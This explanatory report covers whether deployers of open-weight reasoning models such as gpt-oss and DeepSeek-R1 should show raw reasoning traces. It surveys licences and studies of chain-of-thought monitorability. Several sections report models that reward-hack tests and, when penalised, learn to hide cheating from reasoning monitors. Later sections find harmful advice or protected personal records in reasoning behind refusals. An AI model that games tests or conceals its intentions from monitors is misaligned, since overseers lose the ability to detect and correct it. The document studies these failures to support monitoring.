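The gpt-oss licence, Apache 2.0, has no condition about what an application displays, so it does not require deployers to hide the raw reasoning. People who pass the model on must include a copy of the licence, keep certain notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also provides the model without any warranty, so a deployer whose users complain about something in a trace will have difficulty holding OpenAI responsible.

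The models also come with a usage policy. Hugging Face's *Welcome OpenAI gpt-oss* describes the licence as Apache 2.0 "with a small complementary use policy". The policy as released requires users to comply with applicable law and contains no rule about reasoning. In section 4.4 of the model card, OpenAI says only that developers "should not" show the reasoning directly, and it doesn't cite the policy.

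OpenAI's *Service Terms* require customers of its own API to follow the API's documentation and to ensure that their end users do too, so an instruction in that documentation can be part of a contract. But someone who downloads gpt-oss, or rents it from another company, is not using OpenAI's API. OpenAI doesn't send raw reasoning to the API customers it has most control over, and it has very little control over the deployers who have all of it.

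Companies that host a model can add rules beyond those in its licence. DeepSeek released V4-Pro-0813, an August 2026 update, under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. But according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), NVIDIA's trial terms govern the version it hosts, and a separate NVIDIA agreement covers use of the model.

A host could require customers to follow OpenAI's advice in its terms, and close the accounts of those who ignored it. Withholding the reasoning from customers would be simpler, but OpenAI has asked hosts to return it, and many applications need it for tool calls.

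Other open-weight models can have different conditions. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence specific to that model. A deployer can't assume this licence allows as much as Apache 2.0 or MIT, and should read it before deciding what to display.

OpenAI would struggle to enforce its advice on gpt-oss even if it were binding, because it doesn't run the applications and can't revoke access to the weights. Neither section 4.4 nor the developer guide mentions a penalty or a way to report deployers who show raw reasoning. DeepSeek can close an API customer's account, but its terms don't ban showing reasoning, and it cannot cut off people who run the weights themselves.

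The advice could still matter in a legal dispute. If displayed reasoning harmed a user, the deployer would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem, because OpenAI had published a warning. Customers can also make the advice binding by contract. For example, a hospital or school that buys an application built on gpt-oss can require the supplier never to show raw reasoning to patients or pupils.

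## Why not train the reasoning to be fit for display?

OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss because a model that is penalized for writing bad thoughts may learn to leave them out and still misbehave. Anyone checking the reasoning for misbehavior would then miss it. The lack of such training is also why the raw text may be unfit to show to users.

Experiments support the worry about penalizing the reasoning directly. But training on answers alone also changes the reasoning, and a deployer who trains gpt-oss further can unintentionally make its reasoning hard to monitor.

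### Why unpolished reasoning is useful

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the answer, stating a plan to cheat in the reasoning does not lower the score.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, presents raw reasoning as an opportunity to monitor models for misbehaviour. When training scores only the answer, the reasoning can contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. A monitor, usually a second language model, can read the reasoning and block the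 action or pass it to a person.

The paper gives two reasons why a model might write such things down. On a hard task, it needs more steps than it can compute while producing one token, so it has to use the text as working memory. On an easier task, it may write out its steps from habit. Training could remove the habit much more easily than the need, and many ways of cheating, such as switching off a program's tests to make them pass, take little planning.

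OpenAI cites this paper in the gpt-oss model card and hopes that developers who build on the models will set up monitors. The benefit of not training the reasoning for display therefore depends on how deployers use the models. A bank that lets gpt-oss move money has good reason to want reasoning that hasn't been trained to look presentable. A company that offers a homework helper that can only write text, and never monitors its reasoning, gets little benefit but still has to filter or hide the reasoning.

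### How a penalty can teach a model to keep quiet

Suppose a model writes programs and gets one point whenever a program passes its tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time. The tests also have a flaw that lets the model pass every time by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The developer notices the model discussing the flaw in its reasoning, so it adds a monitor that takes off 0.8 points for such talk. The score is now

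$$R = T(a) - 0.8\,M(r)$$

where $T(a)$ is 1 if the program $a$ passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and $M(r)$ is 1 if the monitor objects to the reasoning $r$ and 0 otherwise.

| What the model does | Average score before the penalty | Average score after it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

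Cheating openly now scores worse than honest work, as the developer intended. But silent cheating scores best, because the penalty applies only to talk about cheating. A bigger penalty would lower only the score for open cheating.

This can happen without the model planning any deception. If a few of its attempts happen to cheat without mentioning it, they get high scores, and training makes such attempts more common. Fixing the tests would be better, but the developer is often relying on the monitor because it can't find all their flaws.

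Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported this effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They gave a model coding tasks whose tests it could exploit and used a less capable language model to monitor its reasoning. At first the monitor was useful, because the model often wrote out what it was about to do. When the researchers trained the model against the monitor, it kept cheating but learned to produce reasoning that the monitor didn't flag. OpenAI's warning in the gpt-oss model card about pressure against "bad thoughts" is based on this finding.

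Researchers have since reproduced the result in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. By the end of training, the model cheated almost whenever it could, and the monitor flagged almost none of its reasoning. The model also did not mention its cheating when reasoning about kinds of task that were not in its training.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google applied such a penalty by mistake. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to its reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), a safety report on the company's new model, gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

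During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working.

As a rough calculation, suppose the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, so that every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. About 11 of the first 100 would have been silent, compared with about 46 of the 126. The hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10%. That is a much smaller drop than 61%, so the model was probably also using fewer telltale words about each one.

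The model might have stopped discussing its hacks for another reason, such as becoming more practised at the tasks. To check, Google looked at a comparable run in which the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, and found that talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from comparing two small runs.

The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end of the run, so a monitor could have caught many of them. It might have hidden more with a longer run or a heavier penalty. Google cites the case as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

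### What DeepSeek trained into R1's reasoning

DeepSeek did put training pressure on the reasoning of R1, in two ways. The first was a reward for using one language consistently, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

with both counts taken from the reasoning. If a user asks a question in English and 10 of the 200 words in the trace are Chinese, the reward is 0.95. DeepSeek added it directly to the rest of the score. In its own tests this made the model perform slightly worse, and DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the result easier to read.

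*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1 still often wrote illegible reasoning despite the language reward. So did R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without that reward, and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Their reasoning mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, but their final answers were coherent. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was easier to read. R1's might have been worse without the language reward, but the reward counts words regardless of whether they make sense, so a string of random English words would earn the full 1.0.

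DeepSeek's language reward probably did little harm to monitorability, since a model can describe a plan to cheat just as well in English. The reward may even help a human reader. It was aimed at legibility, or how easily a reader can follow the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats legibility separately from coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning is there.

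The second kind of pressure is closer to what OpenAI wanted to avoid. DeepSeek scored R1's helpfulness on the final answer alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but it scored harmlessness on the entire response, including the reasoning. To score harmlessness, it trained a separate model on answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

Such training can make reasoning more fit for display. Suppose a user asks how to make a poison, and the model works out the recipe in its reasoning before refusing. If training stops the model from writing the recipe down, its reasoning becomes safer to show. But a monitor reads the reasoning as evidence of what the model is going to do. If the model still plans to ignore an instruction but stops saying so, the text looks better and the deployer is worse off. The same scoring model could reward both leaving out the recipe and hiding the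 plan.

DeepSeek applied this pressure fairly lightly. It used the harmlessness and helpfulness scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. For mathematics and coding problems it used fixed rules to check the answers, so a trace about exploiting a coding test would not have gone to the safety scorer. Google's accidental penalty may have done more damage because it specifically targeted shortcuts. To find out what R1 lost, someone would have to train it twice, with and without the reasoning in the harmlessness score, and see how well a monitor could predict each version's behaviour.

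Showing the reasoning to users can lead a developer to apply this kind of pressure. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers make reasoning visible so that users could report problems. They decided against any recommendation because a developer whose customers read the raw text has legal and commercial reasons to train it to "look safe". OpenAI's advice that deployers not show users the raw reasoning reduces that incentive. How far the same argument justifies hiding the reasoning of closed products is a separate question.

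### Training on answers alone

OpenAI wrote that it put no "direct" pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss, and the word matters. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the weights in the direction

$$A \left[ \nabla \log p(r \mid x) + \nabla \log p(a \mid x, r) \right]$$

averaged over many attempts. The advantage $A$ is the amount by which an attempt scored better than other attempts at the same question $x$. The first term in the brackets makes the reasoning $r$ more likely, and the second does the same for the answer $a$. Even if the developer calculates $A$ from the answer alone, it multiplies both terms. Training therefore favours whatever reasoning came before a good answer.

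This is how the model learns to reason well, but it can also make the reasoning less revealing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tested the remedy that OpenAI's researchers had proposed, which was to train only against monitors that can't see the reasoning. It found that a model could still learn to hide bad behaviour, in two ways:

- **Spillover.** The same weights write the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to write its reasoning in the same way.
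- **Reinforcement through the answer.** Reasoning that looks safe makes a safe-looking answer more likely. The answer earns a reward, and training then reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

If a developer penalises a coding model for admitting in its answers that it has cheated, the model may also stop admitting it in its reasoning, even though the reasoning was not penalised. Researchers tested two countermeasures, which gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

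Korbak and colleagues point to other indirect ways that training can shape the reasoning. If the people who rate a model's answers can also see its reasoning, the reasoning may sway their ratings. And if a developer uses a monitor to find flawed tasks, fixes them and trains again, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that the model exploits without saying so. After several rounds, the developer may have selected for reasoning that doesn't mention the exploits, without ever penalising a trace.

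gpt-oss has had some of this indirect pressure. Its refusal training used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The reasoning of gpt-oss is rawer than R1's in one respect, because OpenAI did not score it for harmlessness, but training has still shaped it. A deployer who finds nothing suspicious in a trace has only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

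### What happens when a deployer trains gpt-oss further

People who retrain gpt-oss don't have to follow OpenAI's restraint. A deployer could penalise offensive reasoning to make the model's reasoning fit for display, but would then run the risk that OpenAI avoided. A deployer can also damage monitorability by rewarding the wrong answers.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained both gpt-oss models and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on three tasks. For each task they trained one version of the model with a correct reward and another with a flawed one. Neither reward took the reasoning into account. The flawed versions learned to

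- write more words than the user's stated limit;
- prefer a response from Google's Gemini to an equally good one from Claude;
- write programs that passed some tests but failed others.

On average, the correctly trained models did these things 5% of the time and the others did them 87% of the time. The researchers gave a monitor each trace, the user's request and a description of the task's intended goal. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model that had learned to hack did so.

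In the length task, models reasoned about how to stay within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times that length. In the coding task, the two gpt-oss models sometimes drafted a faulty program in the reasoning, which the monitor could spot. In some runs, though, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only a little, and on the Gemini task it caught no more hacks, because the models rarely mentioned who had written a response.

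The flawed rewards were harsher than most real mistakes. Faulty tests normally pass correct programs along with some incorrect ones, but here a correct program earned nothing. The monitor also had to judge from the reasoning without seeing the answer, whereas a deployer who wanted to enforce a word limit would count the words. But many faults in an answer are harder to check than its length. The experiment shows that a deployer can't assume gpt-oss will stay monitorable after further training just because OpenAI didn't penalize its reasoning in the original training.

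Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that doesn't require the deployer to know what is wrong with the reward. After a first training run, they gave another language model a sample of attempts with their scores and asked it to describe what seemed to earn high scores. They chose the description that most improved the score of an untrained model. Then they trained again from the start, adding the description to half the prompts while teaching the model to produce the resulting reasoning without it.

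With the remedy, the monitor caught 85% of hacks instead of 18%. The models still hacked 79% of the time, so the deployer still has to fix the hacking that the monitor detects. The remedy also caused false alarms, especially on the Gemini task, where the monitor sometimes flagged models that had learned the right behaviour.

### Training a model to be more open

If training can make reasoning less informative, it can presumably also make it more informative. Two papers from October 2026 report attempts to do this by deliberately applying training pressure to the reasoning in the opposite direction from a penalty on bad thoughts.

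*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about what it goes on to do. The method needs no examples of bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor. It recovered useful signals from models whose reasoning had become too compressed or that had learned to evade a monitor, and it helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour on three safety benchmarks. The researchers have not yet established whether the gains survive later training or carry over to other forms of misbehaviour.

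*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) plants an influence in the prompt, such as a hint that points to a particular answer. One call to a language model checks whether the answer follows the influence, and a separate call checks whether the reasoning openly cites it as a reason. The reward depends on both:

| | Reasoning cites the influence | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer follows the influence** | +4 | −2 |
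| **Answer does not follow it** | −2 | 0 |

A model that follows a hint and hides doing so loses points, which is the reverse of the incentive in the coding example. But the model earns more by following the hint and admitting it than by ignoring the hint. A developer would need to make sure the training did not make the model easier to mislead.

These results weaken any general rule that developers should leave reasoning alone. Korbak and colleagues also allow for exceptions, since they think supervising the reasoning could sometimes make a model behave so much better that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability. The danger is in rewarding reasoning for looking good, whether or not the model's behaviour improves.

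More open reasoning is still not fit for display, and may be even less fit. After Yan and Hewitt's remedy, one model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" before writing a program. An engineer would want to see that sentence, but a company selling a coding tool would not want its customers to see it above their code. One text can't easily serve both, so a deployer that wants to show users some of the reasoning would do better to give them a separate summary and keep the raw trace for its engineers.

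### Reasoning that is no longer in the text

All of this assumes that the model writes its reasoning in words. Before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". The article's tags include "recurrent depth" and "latent reasoning". A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This lets it do more of its reasoning in latent form, as internal numbers, and write less of it down.

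Astra is a closed product, and the report doesn't show that gpt-oss or any other open-weight model works this way. But if open-weight developers adopt the technique, deployers will have a shorter text to filter and less to monitor. Not penalizing that text in training won't help deployers monitor steps that never appear in it. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such designs could remove the need to reason in words, and suggested that developers who choose one should explain the decision when they release the model.

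Deployers of open-weight models would have one advantage over customers of a closed product, because they can record the model's internal numbers as it runs. They can't read these numbers like text, but they can train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that its method improved predictions of unsafe behaviour, both by a probe and by monitors that read the text. The models it tested still reasoned in words, however, so a probe might do less well on a model that mostly doesn't.

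## What does raw reasoning contain that users should not see?

Researchers have found dangerous advice, personal data and passwords in the reasoning of models whose answers contained none of them. The evidence is strongest for reasoning that repeats confidential text from the prompt. In one set of tests, 3% to 49% of replies contained protected personal records in the reasoning but not in the answer. In early tests, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller related models often gave dangerous advice in their reasoning and then refused in their answers. This was rare in a larger test from 2026 that counted only severe cases. There is little data on false statements in reasoning.

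Most of these rates come from tests that researchers designed to provoke a problem. None of the studies measured harm to real users.

### Harmful content behind a refusal

Raw reasoning can include ways to do something dangerous even when the model then declines to help. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to break into the United Nations' computer networks. The model's reasoning includes phishing emails and attacks through suppliers, along with a note that this is illegal, and then the model answers only that it can't assist.

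To find out how often this happens, they gave harmful requests from four public test sets to R1 and to R1-70b, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. GPT-4o graded the reasoning and the answer separately, using the same instructions for both. The table shows the percentage of texts GPT-4o considered safe.

| Test set | R1 reasoning | R1 answer | R1-70b reasoning | R1-70b answer |
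|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (breaches of laws and company policies) | 48.5 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 46.0 |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 4.8 | 7.4 | 20.2 | 22.3 |
| Code Interpreter (running malicious code) | 38.9 | 49.6 | 35.0 | 43.2 |
| WildGuard (attempts to get around refusals) | 18.9 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 28.7 |

The reasoning was less safe than the answers in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 14 percentage points, but most of the answers were unsafe too. A deployer who hid R1's reasoning would still have shown users unsafe answers to 93% of the cyberattack requests.

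*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer in the same reply, which these totals don't show. It tested seven R1 models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter version to the full R1. On StrongReject, a set of requests that break usage policies, 22.4% of replies combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer and another 41.1% were safe throughout, so more than a third of the safe answers followed unsafe reasoning. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests, 8.1% of replies combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer.

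Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They chose it because it agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 replies, more than three alternatives did. They excluded another 88 replies that people found too ambiguous to label, so its accuracy on all replies was probably lower. Its error rate of about 12% is larger than the 8.1% from WildJailbreak, so grading mistakes could account for much of that result. They are less likely to explain the StrongReject figure.

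*SafeChain* combined results from models of very different quality. In a separate part of the study, the smallest R1 model replied safely to 19% of the StrongReject requests, while the full R1 replied safely to 85%.

A larger test from 2026 reports each model separately and includes gpt-oss. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models. The prompts came from seven collections of harmful requests, attempts to get around refusals and real conversations with ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 scored the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 5 on 20 kinds of harm, and a text counted as unsafe if its average score for any of them reached 4. These are the results for some of the open-weight models:

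| Model | Unsafe reasoning, safe answer | Safe reasoning, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24% | 0.06% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |

For gpt-oss-20b, 0.02% is about eight replies out of 41,000. This study's rates are far below those in *SafeChain*, even for the small R1 models that both studies tested. Its prompts were milder on the whole, and it counted only severe cases. Each study's rates depend on what the researchers asked and what they counted, so neither study gives the true rate.

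In one severe case, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B, a Chinese model, how to poison someone's food, and its reasoning covered types of poison, doses and ways to avoid detection. The model's answer was a refusal with advice on getting help.

Despite its low rate, gpt-oss-20b produced reasoning that was slightly more harmful on average than its answers. The reasoning had an average harm score of 1.033 and the answers 1.011, the second-largest gap among the 15 models. Both averages are close to the minimum of 1, but the gap is what one would expect if OpenAI trained the answers, but not the reasoning, to follow its policies. This test did not count reasoning that scored 2 or 3 as unsafe, but a deployer whose users are children might object to it.

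Turning reasoning on can also affect the answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, up to 8 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers was 1.7 to 9.1 points higher, although the difference for the largest model was not statistically significant. Counting replies with unsafe reasoning as well raised the increase to 5.2 to 13.4 points. Part of this increase comes from the measure itself, because a reply with reasoning has two texts that could be unsafe instead of one. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the replies, and people did not check its labels.

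### Can a grader tell planning from refusing?

Reasoning is harder to grade than a finished answer. A model may restate a harmful request while deciding how to respond, or list dangerous methods as things to avoid. A classifier trained on finished answers may flag both.

Zhou and colleagues describe a borderline case in which a user wanted to reword academic articles to get past plagiarism checkers. The model recognised the problem early in its reasoning and then planned advice on legitimate paraphrasing. The researchers treat such reasoning as a hidden risk, though a less serious one than the United Nations example, because it contains general information related to the request. A deployer might reasonably consider it harmless.

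Graders can also miss one dangerous paragraph in a trace that runs to thousands of words, and a user who sees the trace can copy that paragraph. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) warns that a single safety score for the whole trace may not capture an unsafe idea that the model considers briefly before giving a safe response.

Li and colleagues checked their graders against three people on 80 samples, and the graders agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. This supports the average score, but it is weaker evidence about rare severe cases, since 80 samples are unlikely to contain many of them unless someone chose the samples to include them.

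### Personal data

Tests for personal data are easier to grade, because software can look for a particular name, date or number. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) invented 20 people and wrote a profile of 26 facts for each, such as age and health conditions. They asked models acting as these people's assistants whether to share each fact in eight situations, including booking a restaurant and seeing a doctor. They told the models to write placeholders such as `<name>` in their reasoning instead of the real information.

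The models mostly did not follow the instruction to use placeholders for private data in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of its traces, and most of the others did so in fewer than 1%. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to detect private data, and it found at least one private fact in 49% of R1's traces and 55% of those from Alibaba's QwQ. The lowest and highest rates, 19% and 78%, came from two versions of s1, a research model built on Qwen2.5.

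The researchers then read 100 traces with private data to find out why it appeared. About three-quarters of the cases were simple recall. For example, when asked whether to share the user's age, the model wrote the age down before deciding. This helps explain why longer reasoning put private data in more traces. When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of traces containing private data rose by 12 percentage points. The answers became about 10 points more private, so a deployer who tested only the answers would have seen an improvement.

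Whether this counts as a leak depends on who reads the trace. In *Leaky Thoughts*, the private facts belong to the person the assistant works for, who can usually see them without harm. The restaurant should not see them, and neither should an employee who reads the deployer's logs but doesn't need to know a customer's health conditions. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) defines a leak to include exposure to people who later get access to stored traces. But it counts only personal data that reappears in much the same form as in the prompt, so it would miss a trace that described a 41-year-old as "in his early forties".

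Hiding the reasoning field does not hide all the reasoning, because models sometimes continue to reason in the answer. Green and colleagues found signs of this in 5.6% of outputs on average and 6.0% of R1's. They searched for phrases that often begin a trace, such as "Okay," and "I need to", so they may have counted some ordinary answers too. In one clear case, R1 used a placeholder correctly and refused to reveal the user's age, but then started reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41.

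Many answers leak sensitive information without any such confusion. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four reasoning models on tasks in which an agent uses several tools and can infer something sensitive by combining their results. Of 4,000 trace-and-answer pairs, 2,855 leaked in both the trace and the answer, 440 only in the trace, and 402 only in the answer. Hiding the traces would have prevented the 440 trace-only leaks, or 11% of all pairs, but the answers would still have leaked in the other 3,257 cases.

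Green and colleagues replaced each private fact in the model's reasoning with a placeholder, then let the model finish. On average, the answers became 3 points more private, but the models shared 8 points fewer of the facts they should have shared. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, instead trained models to follow instructions while they reason. This improved results on privacy tests by up to 51.9 points, though the models sometimes became worse at their tasks. Because this method trains the reasoning directly, a deployer who also monitors the reasoning should check that the monitor still works afterwards.

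### What the deployer put in the prompt

Showing users their own data is less of a problem than showing them information they should not have. A deployer may put customer records, passwords or business rules in the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before the conversation) and tell the model to keep them confidential.

In November 2026, Otroshi Shahreza tested whether a model's reasoning or answers would reveal personal data it had been told to withhold (*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, 2026). Each system prompt described a service, such as a hospital's patient portal or a tax office's help desk, and included invented records for three people. It also identified the logged-in user and told the model never to give that user anyone else's data. The user then asked for another person's details, directly or indirectly, in one of six languages.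 Software searched the reasoning and the answer for details such as identity numbers, addresses and diagnoses.

All four families of reasoning models in the test (Qwen3, Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and Apertus) sometimes repeated protected records in their reasoning but not in their answers. This happened in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model.

Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B would have improved privacy only if the deployer hid the reasoning from users. With reasoning off, 55% of the model's answers contained protected data. With reasoning on, 42% did, but 65% of replies contained it in the answer or the reasoning. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, the larger reasoning version of Olmo, rarely revealed records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them in the answer or the reasoning. Only 3% of Gemma 4 31B's replies did, so the choice of model also makes a big difference.

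Even when users asked questions that had nothing to do with personal data, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated other people's protected records in up to 32% of its replies. This result is probably the closest in this section to ordinary use, although the prompt contained three complete records, which made repetition easy.

Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce these hidden leaks in any model. This agrees with the placeholder result in *Leaky Thoughts*.

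The software's counts are probably too low. Otroshi Shahreza also had gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B grade the outputs. The two models agreed with the software on 94% to 99% of answers but found more leaks in the reasoning. This was partly because they graded the reasoning too strictly, counting a diagnosis even when the user had already named it in the question.

Hidden reasoning can still reach the user later if the application sends it back to the model, as some models require. In one test, Otroshi Shahreza gave each model its earlier reasoning but removed the other person's record from the prompt. When the user asked what the model had found, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 almost never did this.

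A refusal can also reveal private information. When asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. It answered "no" for most of the remaining people without one. The model looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding whether to refuse, so a user who noticed the pattern could guess the diagnosis without seeing the trace.

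Two earlier studies found passwords in reasoning. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model of that name, describes a test in which the system prompt contains a password that the model must not reveal unless the user already knows it. The model sometimes wrote out the password in its reasoning to compare it with what the user had typed, then gave a correct answer that did not contain the password.

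*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) used similar tasks, such as keeping a campfire story secret until the storyteller gives a password. It found that reasoning often contained the secrets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, almost never revealed them in its answers, but the summaries of its reasoning often included passwords, so a summary can also give away a deployer's secrets.

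Researchers can easily count passwords and identity numbers in traces because software can search for exact matches. A business rule, such as the shop's bigger discount for customers who threaten to leave, is harder to count because it can appear without any of the shop's words, as in "I can go higher if they're about to cancel." A shop therefore can't use the rates for records to predict how often its discount rule will appear. But the model has to use the rule to decide what to offer, so the rule may well appear in the trace whenever a customer asks for a discount.

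### False statements

Raw reasoning can contain false statements that do not appear in the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's traces, describes reasoning models as exploring and checking several solutions and then summarising the best one. A trace therefore includes solutions the model rejected.

Suppose a user asks which is greater, 9.11 or 9.8, and the model reasons:

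> 11 is more than 8, so 9.11 is greater. Wait, 9.8 is the same as 9.80, and 80 hundredths is more than 11. So 9.8 is greater.

The answer, "9.8 is greater", is correct. The first sentence of the reasoning is false, and although the model corrects it later, a user who watches the text appear and stops after that sentence gets the wrong answer.

Now suppose a user asks how many days there are from 25 February to 5 March 2028:

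> February has 28 days, so it is 3 days to the end of February and 5 more to 5 March. That makes 8.

The model's final answer is "8 days", but 2028 is a leap year, so February has 29 days and the correct answer is 9. Hiding the reasoning would not protect the user from this mistake, because the answer contains it too. It would only remove the line that shows where the model went wrong, though users may not notice that line.

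Only the first kind of mistake is a reason to hide the reasoning but show the answer, so a useful study would have to count the two kinds separately. The hallucination rates that OpenAI published for gpt-oss cover only answers. *Beyond Safe Answers* comes closer because it tested whether safety training had damaged a model's reasoning. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o judged every step to be correct in 59.8% of traces before the training and 69.0% after it. About 40% of traces before the training therefore contained at least one step that GPT-4o considered wrong.

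That 40% includes mistakes the model later corrected as well as mistakes that led to a wrong answer. It may also include correct steps that GPT-4o misjudged. GPT-4o did badly on the school exam that OpenAI used to introduce o1, so it is not an ideal judge of another model's mathematics. A deployer also can't infer much from a rate for mathematics about traces on medicine or law, where users may find false statements harder to recognise.

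### From test prompts to ordinary use

A rate measured on harmful prompts applies only to the harmful requests an application receives. Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests a month, and 1% of them ask for something dangerous. At the StrongReject rate of 22.4%, about 224 of those 1,000 requests would get a safe answer with unsafe reasoning behind it. At the 0.06% rate that Li and colleagues found for R1, fewer than one would. The estimates differ by a factor of almost 400, though both rates come from published tests of R1 models.

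The wording of prompts alone can change a result greatly. When Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is not a reasoning model, complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. They point out that a deployer would not see such maximum rates in use.

Most of the DeepSeek and Qwen results here are for R1 and Qwen3, which their developers have since replaced, so deployers can't assume that the same rates apply to the newer models. The newer models' reasoning may be safer, or it may be longer and therefore more likely to repeat private data.

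The danger with personal records does not depend on how many users have bad intentions, because a harmless question may be enough to bring records from the prompt into the reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza concludes that deployers should not give a model other people's sensitive records without proper safeguards. All of these tests ran without outside controls, such as software that loads only the logged-in user's record. A deployer with such controls should see far fewer leaks.

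The studies count text that might harm someone if the wrong person read it. They do not show that anyone acted on a dangerous trace or lost money because of a leaked one. Displaying dangerous advice could add little harm, because the methods in the United Nations example are widely known and someone determined to see such a trace can run an open-weight model at home. But if a hospital's application shows one patient another patient's diagnosis, the second patient is harmed as soon as the first reads it.

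## Does seeing raw reasoning help users?

Raw reasoning can reveal mistakes that aren't visible in the answer, but there is little evidence that reading it helps people catch more of them. In the most direct test, people judged DeepSeek-R1's answers correctly 60% of the time when they saw its full reasoning and 54% of the time when they saw only the answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a much larger experiment, people who saw shortened reasoning agreed with the model more, even when they had information the model lacked.

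The reasoning of open-weight models also often leaves out things that changed their answers, although it mentions such things far more often than the answers do.

### The case for showing it

Programmers are among those who want to see raw reasoning. Ronacher regrets that closed products hide their traces and is thankful that open-weight models reveal them. But he finds the traces long and confusing, and thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay on Substack, argues that companies using AI in critical applications should get full traces, and that regulators of high-risk systems need decisions they can audit.

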